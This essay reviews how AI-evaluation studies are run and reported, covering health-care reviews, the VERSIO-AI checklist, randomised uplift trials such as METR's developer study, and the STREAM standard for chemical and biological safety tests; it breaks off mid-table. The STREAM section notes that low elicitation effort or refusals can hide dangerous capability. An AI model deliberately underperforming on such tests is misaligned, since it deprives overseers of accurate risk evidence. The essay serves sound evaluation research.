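Studies of language models in health care are harder to combine because they report different measures, such as the percentage of correct answers, an average rating out of five or a school reading level. For this reason, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) summarises each family of metrics separately across 247 studies instead of running a formal meta-analysis. It also rescales all results to run from 0 to 1, but uses the rescaled values only for description.

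The common scale can mislead even as a description. Median accuracy was 0.85 in studies that used rating scales and 0.72 in those that gave percentages, probably because a grader who gives four out of five doesn't mean that 80% of the answer is correct. Matsuoka and colleagues also treated accuracy and the area under the curve as equivalent, but a model that guesses would get an area of about 0.5 and, on questions with four options, an accuracy of about 0.25.

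The category labels also need checking. The review gives the models a low average score of 0.58 for "fairness and inclusiveness" and suggests that they struggle to produce equitable answers. But its list of terms for that category includes "concise" and "comprehensive", so the low score may partly reflect answers that were too long or incomplete rather than unfair.

Other choices in the review are worth copying. When a study tested several models, Matsuoka and colleagues averaged their results, and showed that using the best model instead would have raised mean accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78. They also used one value per category from each study and calculated intervals by resampling whole studies, so a paper with fifty numbers had no more influence than a paper with one.

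They did not use PROBAST+AI because they judged expert assessment impractical for so many studies. Instead, they gave each study up to five points for details such as naming the model and stating the sample size. They acknowledge that this score measures completeness of reporting, not validity, so getting nearly the same results from only the high-scoring studies doesn't show that bias was absent.

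### Shared questions and averages of old models

The formulas for pooling usually assume that studies make independent errors. Suppose twenty teams each give the same model the same 100 public cases, and it gets about 70 right each time. A standard meta-analysis would treat this as 2,000 cases and report an accuracy of 70%, give or take 2 points. But there are only 100 distinct cases, and if they happen to be easy for the model, all twenty results will be too high. The correct margin is about 9 points. A random-effects model makes this worse, if anything, because twenty matching results bring the estimated between-study variance (τ²) close to zero.

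Pooled studies may share test cases, so a meta-analysis can count the same case more than once. In the radiology audit by Suh and colleagues, most of the studies that tested models on cases took them from public collections. The three-level model of Vaccaro and colleagues handles several results from one experiment, but it doesn't solve this problem. It also weights results by the variation among participants and ignores the variation among test items, even though some experiments used 500 images and others 15. Vaccaro and colleagues list this as a limitation. If authors published the result for every case, a meta-analyst could see which studies share cases and count each case once.

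Averaging over different models is a more basic problem. If one model gets 40% of cases right and its successor gets 64%, the mean of 52% describes neither. The mean also drops if someone publishes another study of the older model, even though neither model has changed. Doctors can still learn about a drug from a 2015 trial because the drug is the same, but people choosing a chatbot today don't need to know the average score of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

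One response is to pool the results for each model separately. Takita and colleagues also did this, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were significantly less accurate than expert physicians, but found no significant difference for GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. The newer models may have caught up, but only two studies tested GPT-4o and four tested Claude 3 Opus, so the analysis might have missed a real gap. Of the 33 models in the review, 21 appeared in only one study each, so their results could not be pooled separately.

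Meta-regression fits a line across all the studies, relating each result to some feature of the study, such as the model's release date. The line might show accuracy rising by ten points a year, which is more useful than a single mean. The release date is better than the publication date because new papers often test old models. But researchers also switch to harder cases as models improve, which can flatten the line even if progress is fast. Extending the line to an untested model is a forecast and needs to be labelled as one.

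A living review deals with the delay by repeating its search on a schedule and adding new studies as they appear. Researchers kept one for prediction models during the covid-19 pandemic, when hundreds of models came out within months. But even a review updated every month will be out of date if the papers it covers appear a year after the models they evaluate.

Testing a current model on a large set of new cases will often be a quicker and more accurate way to measure how well it diagnoses patients than pooling studies of earlier models. Pooling makes more sense for experiments like those Vaccaro and colleagues collected, because recruiting people is expensive and human habits change more slowly than software.

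## VERSIO-AI: academic papers that test general-purpose models

Many researchers test an existing model without running a trial or building anything of their own. Suppose two law lecturers publish this abstract:

> We asked ChatGPT 200 multiple-choice questions about tenancy law. It answered 61% correctly, compared with 78% for housing advisers. Large language models are not yet fit to advise tenants.

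VERSIO-AI is a 13-item checklist by Gringras and Salahshoor for academic papers that test general-purpose models. They argue that clinical guidelines don't cover tests of off-the-shelf models, even in medicine. This is overstated, because TRIPOD-LLM applies to health studies that only evaluate an existing model, and CHART applies to studies of chatbots' health advice. Their argument is stronger for law, coding and education, although there are other general proposals. The *GUIDE-LLM checklist* is for researchers who use language models in a project, and covers reporting of the version, access date, settings and prompts. *EvalCards* (2025) offers a standard format for reporting evaluations of AI models, based on a review of 68 papers about poor reporting.

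### The distance from the best available model

The case for VERSIO-AI is based on a large audit by Gringras and Salahshoor. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and this identified 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They also used it to read the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a machine-readable copy.

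They measured distance on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model it tested from the score of the best model publicly available on the day of the test.

The median gap among the 12,668 papers they could score was 10.45 points, and it grew by 4.07 points a year. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 10.45 points is roughly nine months of progress at that rate.

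Researchers may also get less out of a model than it can do. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and other effort used to draw out a model's performance in a test. Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the gap between what papers report and what the best systems can do. It includes the effect of papers often testing older or cheaper models with little effort. They don't reduce the gap to one number, but small losses can compound. If each of nine shortcuts cuts a model's remaining performance by 10%, the model keeps only 39% (0.9⁹). In their own illustration, the score on a benchmark of software bugs falls from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps, but six of the steps are estimates and the other three also involve a change of model.

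Readers usually can't tell how much effort went into a test. Among full texts on models with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. Among those on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Authors described their prompting strategy much more often (71.9%).

### Assumed dates and unnamed versions

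Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. For papers without a known date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

Suppose a paper published on 1 September 2025 tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and doesn't give the test date. The rule puts the test on 5 March, when the best model was OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 points, so the gap is 12.7 points. If the researchers ran the test in late August, after the release of GPT-5, the gap was 20 points.

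The choice of 180 days therefore has a large effect on the results:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) | Growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The 180-day figure is close to the typical time between submitting a paper and publishing it. But researchers have to run their tests and write them up before submitting, so the real delay for journal articles is probably longer and the gap smaller. For preprints, which researchers can post as soon as they finish, the delay may be shorter and the gap larger.

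Among the 746 scored papers that stated their test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. That is close to the result for a one-year delay, so 180 days may be too short. Alternatively, authors who record the date may be more careful to test a recent model. The audit can't distinguish these explanations.

Papers that say only "ChatGPT", like the one on tenancy law, cause a similar problem. Gringras and Salahshoor scored 1,897 such papers as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The full text of 189 of these named the model, which was better than the assumed one in 119 cases and never worse. The median gap falls to 7.49 points if every paper with an unversioned mention of ChatGPT is left out. It falls to 2.21 if every such mention is assumed to mean the best model ChatGPT then offered, but that assumption is too generous because many researchers used older versions.

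The gap is positive under every assumption, but this is nearly guaranteed because researchers can hardly test a model better than the best one available. The main finding is the size of the gap, which is quite uncertain. The gap's growth is more informative, as it is also positive for every assumed delay.

The gap in points would also widen if models began to improve faster, so its growth doesn't prove that researchers are falling further behind in time. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the delay directly in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. For medical papers that named a model in the title or abstract, they counted the time from the release of the newest named model to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. They grouped "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, which probably makes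 some papers look more out of date than they are. But the delay still grew by nearly three months a year when they counted only papers on model families that were still receiving new releases.

Randomised trials tested models more than a year older than those in other studies, mainly because 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found almost no difference in model age between trials and other studies when both tested families still under development. Only 22 trials tested such a family, however, so slow research may still explain part of the gap.

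### From one model to "AI"

The lecturers tested one product and drew a conclusion about large language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts generalize in a similar way. They counted "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" as a general claim and "the LLM tested" as a specific one. DeepSeek V4 Flash classified the abstracts, and the researchers corrected for its errors using 231 papers that both of them had coded by hand. The estimate would be 50.2% with one coder's labels and 58.6% with the other's. General claims also seem to be getting more common. In papers with human labels, their share rose from 42.4% for 2022–2024 to 59.9% for 2025–2026.

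A team that finds the same weakness in all ten leading models it tests has fairly good grounds for writing about "language models", but the audit counts its abstract in the same way as the lecturers' abstract.

The data did not support one of the audit's registered hypotheses, that papers with negative conclusions had tested especially old models. After adjustment for field, year and journal, the models in these papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available than those in papers with positive conclusions (95% interval from 0.79 closer to 0.20 further away). Errors in classifying the conclusions could hide a somewhat larger difference. Still, on this evidence, the use of old models is as much a reason to discount positive papers as negative ones.

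Gringras and Salahshoor disclose several departures from the audit's registered plan. They had promised to pause if three language models agreed on a paper's main tested model less than 80% of the time, but they continued when agreement was 79.2%. They also settled disagreements between the human coders with a language model directed by one of the two, instead of an independent third reviewer. These departures matter more for the exact percentages than for the overall pattern.

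The audit can't show whether a better model would change any paper's conclusion, because nobody reran the tests. A stronger model might answer 90% of the tenancy questions correctly, or it might do no better if the questions were ambiguous.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, responds to the audit by separating the age of a model from whether a claim still holds. The claim that models do worse than housing advisers could be out of date after one release, while a finding about how much tenants trust confident answers might last for years. In 40 papers that Iacono selected to cover a wide range of topics, the newest model was typically 281 days old at publication, and only three papers clearly included a rerun of part of the test on a successor. The sample is too small and selective to show how common such reruns are.

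### The 13 items applied to the tenancy paper

The table lists the items of VERSIO-AI v1.2, the current version, with invented answers that the lecturers might give. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that editors reject a paper without review if it fails any of the three core items.

| Item | What the lecturers could report |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version (core) | gpt-5.4-mini |
| 2. Provider and access method | OpenAI, through its programming interface |
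| 3. Dates of the test | 4 to 6 May 2026 |
| 4. Tier within the model family, and why | The small version, because advice charities can afford it |
| 5. Declared capability frame (core) | A claim about a model that charities could deploy, not about the best available |
| 6. Comparator | Twelve housing advisers, who answered the same questions |
| 7. Reasoning mode (core) | On |
| 8. Reasoning effort | Low |
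| 9. Tools and retrieval | None, so the model could not look up the law |
| 10. Scaffolding (software that organises the model's work) | None, with one question and one answer per session |
| 11. Prompting strategy | A single instruction with no worked examples, printed in the appendix |
| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | Default settings, three runs per question |
| 13. Match between conclusion and evidence | Conclusion limited to this model and set-up |

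With these answers, a reader can see that the lecturers tested a cheap model on a low setting without access to the law. They would have to replace their last sentence with something like this:

> GPT-5.4 mini, at low reasoning effort and without access to legal sources, did worse than housing advisers in May 2026.

That is less striking, but a charity deciding whether to use the model could learn more from it. The charity would also know what to try next, such as giving the model access to the relevant statutes.

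The checklist's separate specification and the audit paper differ on which core items are grounds for rejection. The specification lists the model version and the test date (items 1 and 3), while the audit paper lists the version, the capability frame and the reasoning mode (items 1, 5 and 7). Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules. The date seems the better choice, because its absence is a main reason why the size of their own gap is so uncertain. An editor can also check for a date in seconds, whereas deciding whether a paper's claims fit the tier of its model requires judgement.

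Like CHART, the checklist has no item on contamination, and none of its 13 item titles mentions registration or how researchers marked the answers or chose the sample size. It also lacks the dated note that Iacono suggests adding when a journal accepts a paper, which would list newer models and the conclusions they might affect. For important claims, Iacono also suggests that authors rerun a small set of cases, chosen in advance, on a newer model.

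### An addition to other guidelines

These omissions would matter less if authors used VERSIO-AI alongside a fuller guideline, as Gringras and Salahshoor mainly intend. They want the groups behind CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD-LLM, DECIDE-AI and STARD-AI to add seven fields to their own checklists: the model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding, prompting and sampling settings. Authors would use VERSIO-AI by itself only where no other guideline applies. No other guideline applies to the tenancy paper, so the omissions would remain there.

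TRIPOD-LLM already covers much of this list. The most useful additions would be items on reasoning mode, tools and scaffolding, which have become important since it was written.

Two researchers proposed VERSIO-AI without running a Delphi process. An audit can show what authors leave out, but not which missing details readers most need or whether editors would enforce the items. Gringras and Salahshoor announced a 60-day public comment period with the September 2026 version of their paper, and expect to revise the items on the capability frame and sampling settings. They have built a website that reports a paper's distance from the best available model, and plan to repeat the audit in 2028. As of December 2026, no journal or guideline group appears to have adopted the checklist, and no one appears to have published a formal critique of its items.

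## Randomised experiments on people who use AI

The law lecturers measured how well a model answered tenancy questions by itself. A charity that wants to give the model to its advisers needs to know whether they do better with it than without it. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning advisers to work with or without the model. This is called an uplift study, although the effect may be zero or negative. Like a clinical trial, it has participants, two arms, an outcome and people who drop out, so authors can apply most of CONSORT with little change.

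For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies of language models. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Nine studies were public and four were under review. The researchers running the other three did not expect to publish them, for commercial or security reasons.

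Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how developers run their own studies. Outsiders depend on model reports for that information, and one interviewee complained that the reports leave out basic facts: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

### Five principles and 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles are internal, external, construct and statistical conclusion validity, which come from a framework that social scientists use to judge what conclusions an experiment can support. The fifth is transparency.

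Internal validity is the extent to which access to AI, and nothing else, caused the difference between the arms. A control participant who opens a chatbot on her phone threatens it, and so does a model that changes during the study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was preparing a cybersecurity experiment when a public model began refusing more requests under the same name. If everyone in the AI arm gets an update on the same day, the comparison with the controls can still be fair, but the result is an average over two versions. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, readers can't tell which treatment the trial tested.

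External validity is how far the result applies to other people, tasks and models. It depends heavily on participants' skill with AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a model at first, but perhaps to succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Under the guidelines, researchers measure experience with AI before randomisation, balance the arms on it, and state which users the result covers. This only partly solves the problem for safety studies, because a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what people could do with it over the next few years, and a trial can only measure what today's users do.

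An outcome has construct validity if it measures the ability the researchers care about. AI can weaken construct validity by changing the task. If examiners mark essays partly on fluency, and a chatbot makes every essay fluent, scores will rise even if the students reason no better.

Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the statistical evidence supports the claim. For new claims about the effects of AI, the framework sets a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Transparency covers the model version, prompts, data and code. The framework adds a fourth transparency level to the three in the TOP guidelines, for results that other teams have reanalysed or repeated.

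Under some of the guidelines, researchers should give the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that a better screen layout isn't counted as a benefit of AI. They should also name one primary outcome in advance, look for harms such as loss of skill, and disclose any free model access they received from the developer.

Most of the 33 guidelines concern how to run a study, so the framework is only partly a reporting guideline. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The framework has no shorter version, on the grounds that strength in one kind of validity can't make up for a gap in another. That is true when judging a study, but it's a weak reason not to mark a few items as essential. A small team that finds 33 items too demanding would probably get more from following six.

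### Control groups that use AI anyway

Keeping a control group away from the treatment is harder in an AI experiment than in most drug trials, because almost anyone can use a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, warns that controls may use one after hours or share information with people in the AI arm. Even participants who follow the rules may read AI-generated text, because search engines now include it in their results.

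Suppose access to a model raises success on a task from 40% to 60%, but 30% of the controls secretly use it and benefit as much as anyone else. The control group's success rate becomes

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%,

and the measured gain falls from 20 points to 14. In a safety study, contamination of this kind makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested precautions such as lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites and scheduling the two groups at different times. They also proposed an amnesty after the study, when controls could admit to using AI without losing their pay or facing another penalty. Paying participants for success makes the task more realistic but also gives controls a reason to cheat.

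Some interviewees would remove rule-breakers from the data. This can introduce a new bias, because the controls who turn to a chatbot may be the ones who are struggling, and removing them makes the control group look more able than it was. Under the framework's better solution, researchers start with an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps the rule-breakers in the control group, and then estimate separately what the effect would have been if everyone had complied. In the example, dividing the 14-point gain by 0.7, the difference between the groups in the share of people who used AI, recovers the true 20 points. Readers can check this only if the report gives the number of controls who used AI. CONSORT's flow item already requires the number of people in each group who received the intended treatment, which for the control group means working without AI.

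### Software developers with and without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, mostly of two hours or less, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

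The main outcome was the time that programmers reported spending on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Relying on a survey of their beliefs would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the direction of the effect.

Contamination was low, with programmers using AI in three of the 54 recorded tasks that METR checked in the no-AI condition. METR also excluded one programmer for widespread cheating. This harmed the comparison less than excluding a control participant from an ordinary trial would, because each programmer had tasks in both conditions.

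Under CONSORT, the report would need a fuller account of missing tasks. Programmers failed to finish 13 tasks, seven of them in the no-AI condition. They chose to drop another 24, and Becker and colleagues give the reasons but not the number in each condition. Eleven of the 24 had proved too hard. If most of those 11 were in the no-AI condition, the remaining no-AI tasks would be easier than the remaining AI tasks, and working with AI would look slower than it was. Becker and colleagues reviewed the dropped tasks and found no sign of this, but readers could have judged it better with the number dropped in each condition.

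They also do not appear to mention registering the trial. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, while the 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how long each task was expected to take. The adjustment is sensible, because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. But without a registered plan, readers can't confirm that the team chose the adjustment in advance.

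The evidence for a slowdown is suggestive rather than strong. The reported interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, well above the framework's threshold of 0.005. Allowing for chance in which programmers took part widens the interval somewhat, and it may then include zero, since the original interval starts at only 2%.

METR (2026) published results in February from a follow-up that began in August 2025. The follow-up used newer tools and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

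| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but says its data are an unreliable guide to how much. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Holding back tasks was a milder problem in the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

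A minority of tasks can account for most of AI's benefit, which weakens METR's point that the bias is limited because only a minority of tasks were missing. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks, of which six take two hours with or without AI, and four take two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut her total from 92 hours to 20. If she submits only the six tasks on which AI makes no difference, even a perfectly run trial will find no effect.

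A CONSORT flow diagram wouldn't show this, because she held back the four tasks before they entered the trial. Authors would have to ask participants what they left out, as METR did. A diagram would show tasks that programmers abandoned after randomisation. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR's post links to the data but doesn't give the number of tasks assigned and completed in each condition.

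*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers. It uses values chosen to lean towards high speedups, to show how much selection could matter, so the upper figure is not a best guess.

METR is considering several new designs. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop programmers from holding any back but make the work less realistic. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or nothing, but even more might then refuse to take part. METR (2026) has since surveyed people on how much AI increases their speed and the value of their work. It describes surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, which seems fair given how wrong the programmers were in 2025.

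### Medical decisions by the public

In an Oxford-led trial, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people without medical training decide what to do about symptoms. The current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the trial, which had 1,298 participants and ten invented medical scenarios. Participants with access to one of three models were no better than the control group at choosing an appropriate course of action and worse at identifying relevant conditions. The models did well on their own, but participants often left out information when they described the scenario and had trouble using the models' suggestions.

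Doctors may have similar difficulties. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly alone. A benchmark score for the model would have poorly predicted the result of either trial.

The summary of the Oxford-led trial omits facts that CONSORT requires in a full report: the size of each arm, what the control group could use, which outcome was primary, where the investigators registered the trial, and the confidence intervals. The intervals matter especially when the finding is "no better". If there were four arms of about 325 people, each person made one decision, and about half chose correctly, the margin of error on the difference between two arms would be about 8 percentage points. Such a trial could easily miss a gain of five points, which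 would matter a great deal if millions of people asked chatbots about their symptoms.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a two-arm trial in which people with little laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks, with or without language models. Together, the tasks model a process with dangerous uses. The investigators registered the trial in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, and this was the largest public trial of its kind.

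*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists the trial as finding no uplift on the primary outcome and a modest benefit at intermediate stages. Readers would need the interval for the primary outcome to know how large an effect the trial ruled out.

The trial was "investigator-blinded", but CONSORT requires authors to say exactly who was blinded, because "investigator" can mean someone who supervises participants, judges their work or analyses the data. The investigators registered their statistical plan before unblinding, a safeguard similar to the masking in the heart trial.

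Tests on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered biology questions or completed coding tasks, and language models made them about four times as accurate. One reason may be that participants can copy a correct answer from the screen but have to carry out a laboratory procedure themselves. The studies also differed in their models, participants and time limits, so the type of task may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model report that gives the size of an "uplift" without the outcome measure could leave readers with either impression of how much models help novices.

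### How many participants a trial needs

A trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%.

Say that 5% of people can complete a hard task without AI, and researchers want to detect a rise to 10%. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

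n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. The fraction comes to 0.1375/0.0025 = 55. At the usual 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so each arm needs about 430 people. At the framework's 0.5% level, z₁ is 2.81 and each arm needs about 730.

Contamination sharply raises the required sample sizes. If 30% of the controls use AI and benefit from it, the control group's success rate rises to 6.5%, and the trial needs about 970 people per arm even at the 5% significance level.

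Few uplift studies come close to this size. A trial of the median size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, with 55 people in each arm, would have roughly a 17% chance of detecting this doubling at the 5% level and 4% at the 0.5% level. (Many studies measure a score instead of success or failure, which usually takes fewer people.) The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* includes a laboratory pilot with five people in each arm. Even if all five with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, a standard exact test would have given a p-value of 0.008, so no result could have been significant at the 0.5% level.

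*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach. It argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do instead of seeking statistical power, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single go/no-go answer. That makes sense for a pilot, where watching ten people closely can show why they fail. But a developer who cites an uplift study as a reason to release a model is making a go/no-go decision, and a detailed description of ten people can't rule out a doubling in the success rate. For small studies, *STREAM (ChemBio)* more usefully recommends that authors make clear what their sample has the power to show.

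The case for the 0.5% significance level is that the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and early false positives could set bad precedents. The framework allows looser levels for replications and very large registered trials, and it treats weaker results as "suggestive" instead of dismissing them. This caution seems reasonable for a claim that AI makes workers more productive.

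For a safety question, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, each in a trial with 430 people per arm. Of these models, 200 double the success rate on a dangerous task from 5% to 10%, and the other 800 have no effect.

| Significance level | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 of 200 | 20 of 800 |
| 0.5% | 100 of 200 | 2 of 800 |

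(The 5% level gives false alarms for only 2.5% of the 800 because half of the chance findings point towards benefit for the user instead of harm.) The stricter level prevents 18 false alarms but misses 60 more dangerous models, so it is better here only if a false alarm is more than three times as bad as a miss. If only 20 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, it would prevent about 22 false alarms and miss six more dangerous models, so it would be better unless a miss were nearly four times as bad as a false alarm. The right level therefore depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of error is.

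A strict level makes more sense when a developer claims that a model is safe. Failing to find a significant effect is not enough, because a small trial will usually miss an effect even if the model has one. The developer should first name the smallest worrying rise in the success rate, such as five percentage points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the model has no effect and the success rate is 5% in both arms, a trial needs about 300 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing this with a 95% interval. With a 99.5% interval it needs about 510, but the chance of wrongly clearing a model that raises success by five points falls from 2.5% to 0.25%.

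## STREAM and other standards for frontier safety evaluations

Developers usually publish the results of their safety tests in model reports. Before releasing a powerful model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The same company often chooses the tests, interprets the scores, decides whether to release the model and writes the report. No journal editor can return the report for revision, and there is no required format.

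Some companies have promised such reports in their policies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that OpenAI has said it will publish the scope of its testing and its reasoning for each decision to deploy. A promise like this lets the company decide how much detail to give.

Developers also face different incentives than they do with an ordinary benchmark such as a coding test, where a high score helps sell the model. A high score on a bioweapons test may force the developer to add safeguards or delay the release, and the developer can get a low score just by putting little effort into elicitation.

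### How STREAM came about

Eight researchers wrote STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) in 2025. Four of them work at METR or SecureBio, which test models for developers. The others include two from the research group GovAI and one from Stanford. The three lead authors each drafted a version, building on an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti of GovAI, then merged the drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tested a near-final version on two model reports. This approach was quicker than a Delphi process, but the experts apparently commented on the criteria without voting on them.

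STREAM cites CONSORT as a precedent and, like CONSORT's explanatory paper, gives a reason and an example of good reporting for each criterion. Both standards cover how a study is reported, not how it is conducted, but STREAM also includes a scoring system.

STREAM covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse, partly because experts agree more about which levels of ability are worrying there than in most other areas. It leaves out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and experiments on people, though it offers some preliminary advice for uplift studies and refers researchers to CONSORT and SPIRIT.

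A developer gets credit only for information in the model report. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores and the model report doesn't repeat them, the report fails the criteria on human scores. This is a little harsh on developers, but it saves readers from searching other papers to find out what a score means.

### From a test score to a decision to release

Suppose a model report contains only this:

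> The model scored 48% on our test of laboratory troubleshooting, while experts scored 62%. We conclude that the model does not need our strictest biological safeguards.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six areas: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation. Each area covers a different way an evaluation's conclusion could be wrong.

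Under threat relevance, the developer describes who might misuse the model, how, and which ability would help them, and states what scores would "rule in" or "rule out" that ability. If the questions are much easier than real laboratory work, a low score is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a high score shows little. If they are much harder, the reverse is true. The developer should include a sample question and answer, with dangerous details removed, so that readers can judge the difficulty.

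The criteria on construction and grading cover the number of questions, their format, the answer key and the graders. If each question has four options, a model that knows only 31% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 48%. The same score on open-ended questions would suggest more knowledge, because guessing helps much less. Strict marking can hide ability, for instance by rejecting a correct answer in unexpected units. When a language model does the grading, readers need to know which one, because some automated graders favour models from their own family. They also need to know whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

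Elicitation matters most for a claim that a model is safe. If the model could answer 64% of the questions correctly but refuses a quarter of them, it will score 48% (0.75 × 64%). Someone who gets around the refusals will have a model that beats the experts. The developer must say which safeguards were active, whether it tried to bypass them, and what prompts, tools and sampling methods it used. Removing the safeguards doesn't always raise the score, so it is better to test both versions than to guess which will do better. On two tests in OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the training that removed them had also damaged the model's abilities.

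For performance, the developer gives an average or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions. In an invented example in STREAM, a model averages 47% under standard conditions. It reaches 64% with extra software to organise its work, more time, and counting only the best of five answers. Readers given only the first figure would learn little about what a determined user could achieve.

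The experts' 62% needs similar scrutiny. If they were tired or unpaid, the figure may be too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If each expert answered only questions in their own speciality, the figure may be higher than any of them would get on the whole test, which makes the model look safer. The developer therefore reports the experts' number, qualifications, time, tools and incentives. A developer that has no human scores must explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing a model only with its predecessors is risky, because each model can seem only a little more capable than the last even as the series becomes dangerous.

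The last area links the results to the decision to release the model. The developer states what it concluded, how much each test contributed to that conclusion, what it did as a result, and what evidence would have changed its mind. In STREAM's example, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. Setting this rule in advance is similar to naming a primary outcome in a clinical trial. Without it, a developer whose model beats the experts could decide afterwards that the benchmark was not very important.

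The developer must also report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. For some past releases, staff had only hours or days. Finally, the developer predicts how much users might improve the model's performance over the next three to six months. If it plans to let anyone download the model, the prediction covers 12 to 24 months, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

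### Half marks and full marks

A report earns half a point on a criterion if it contains all the "minimum" information, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the additional information. The table gives examples.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
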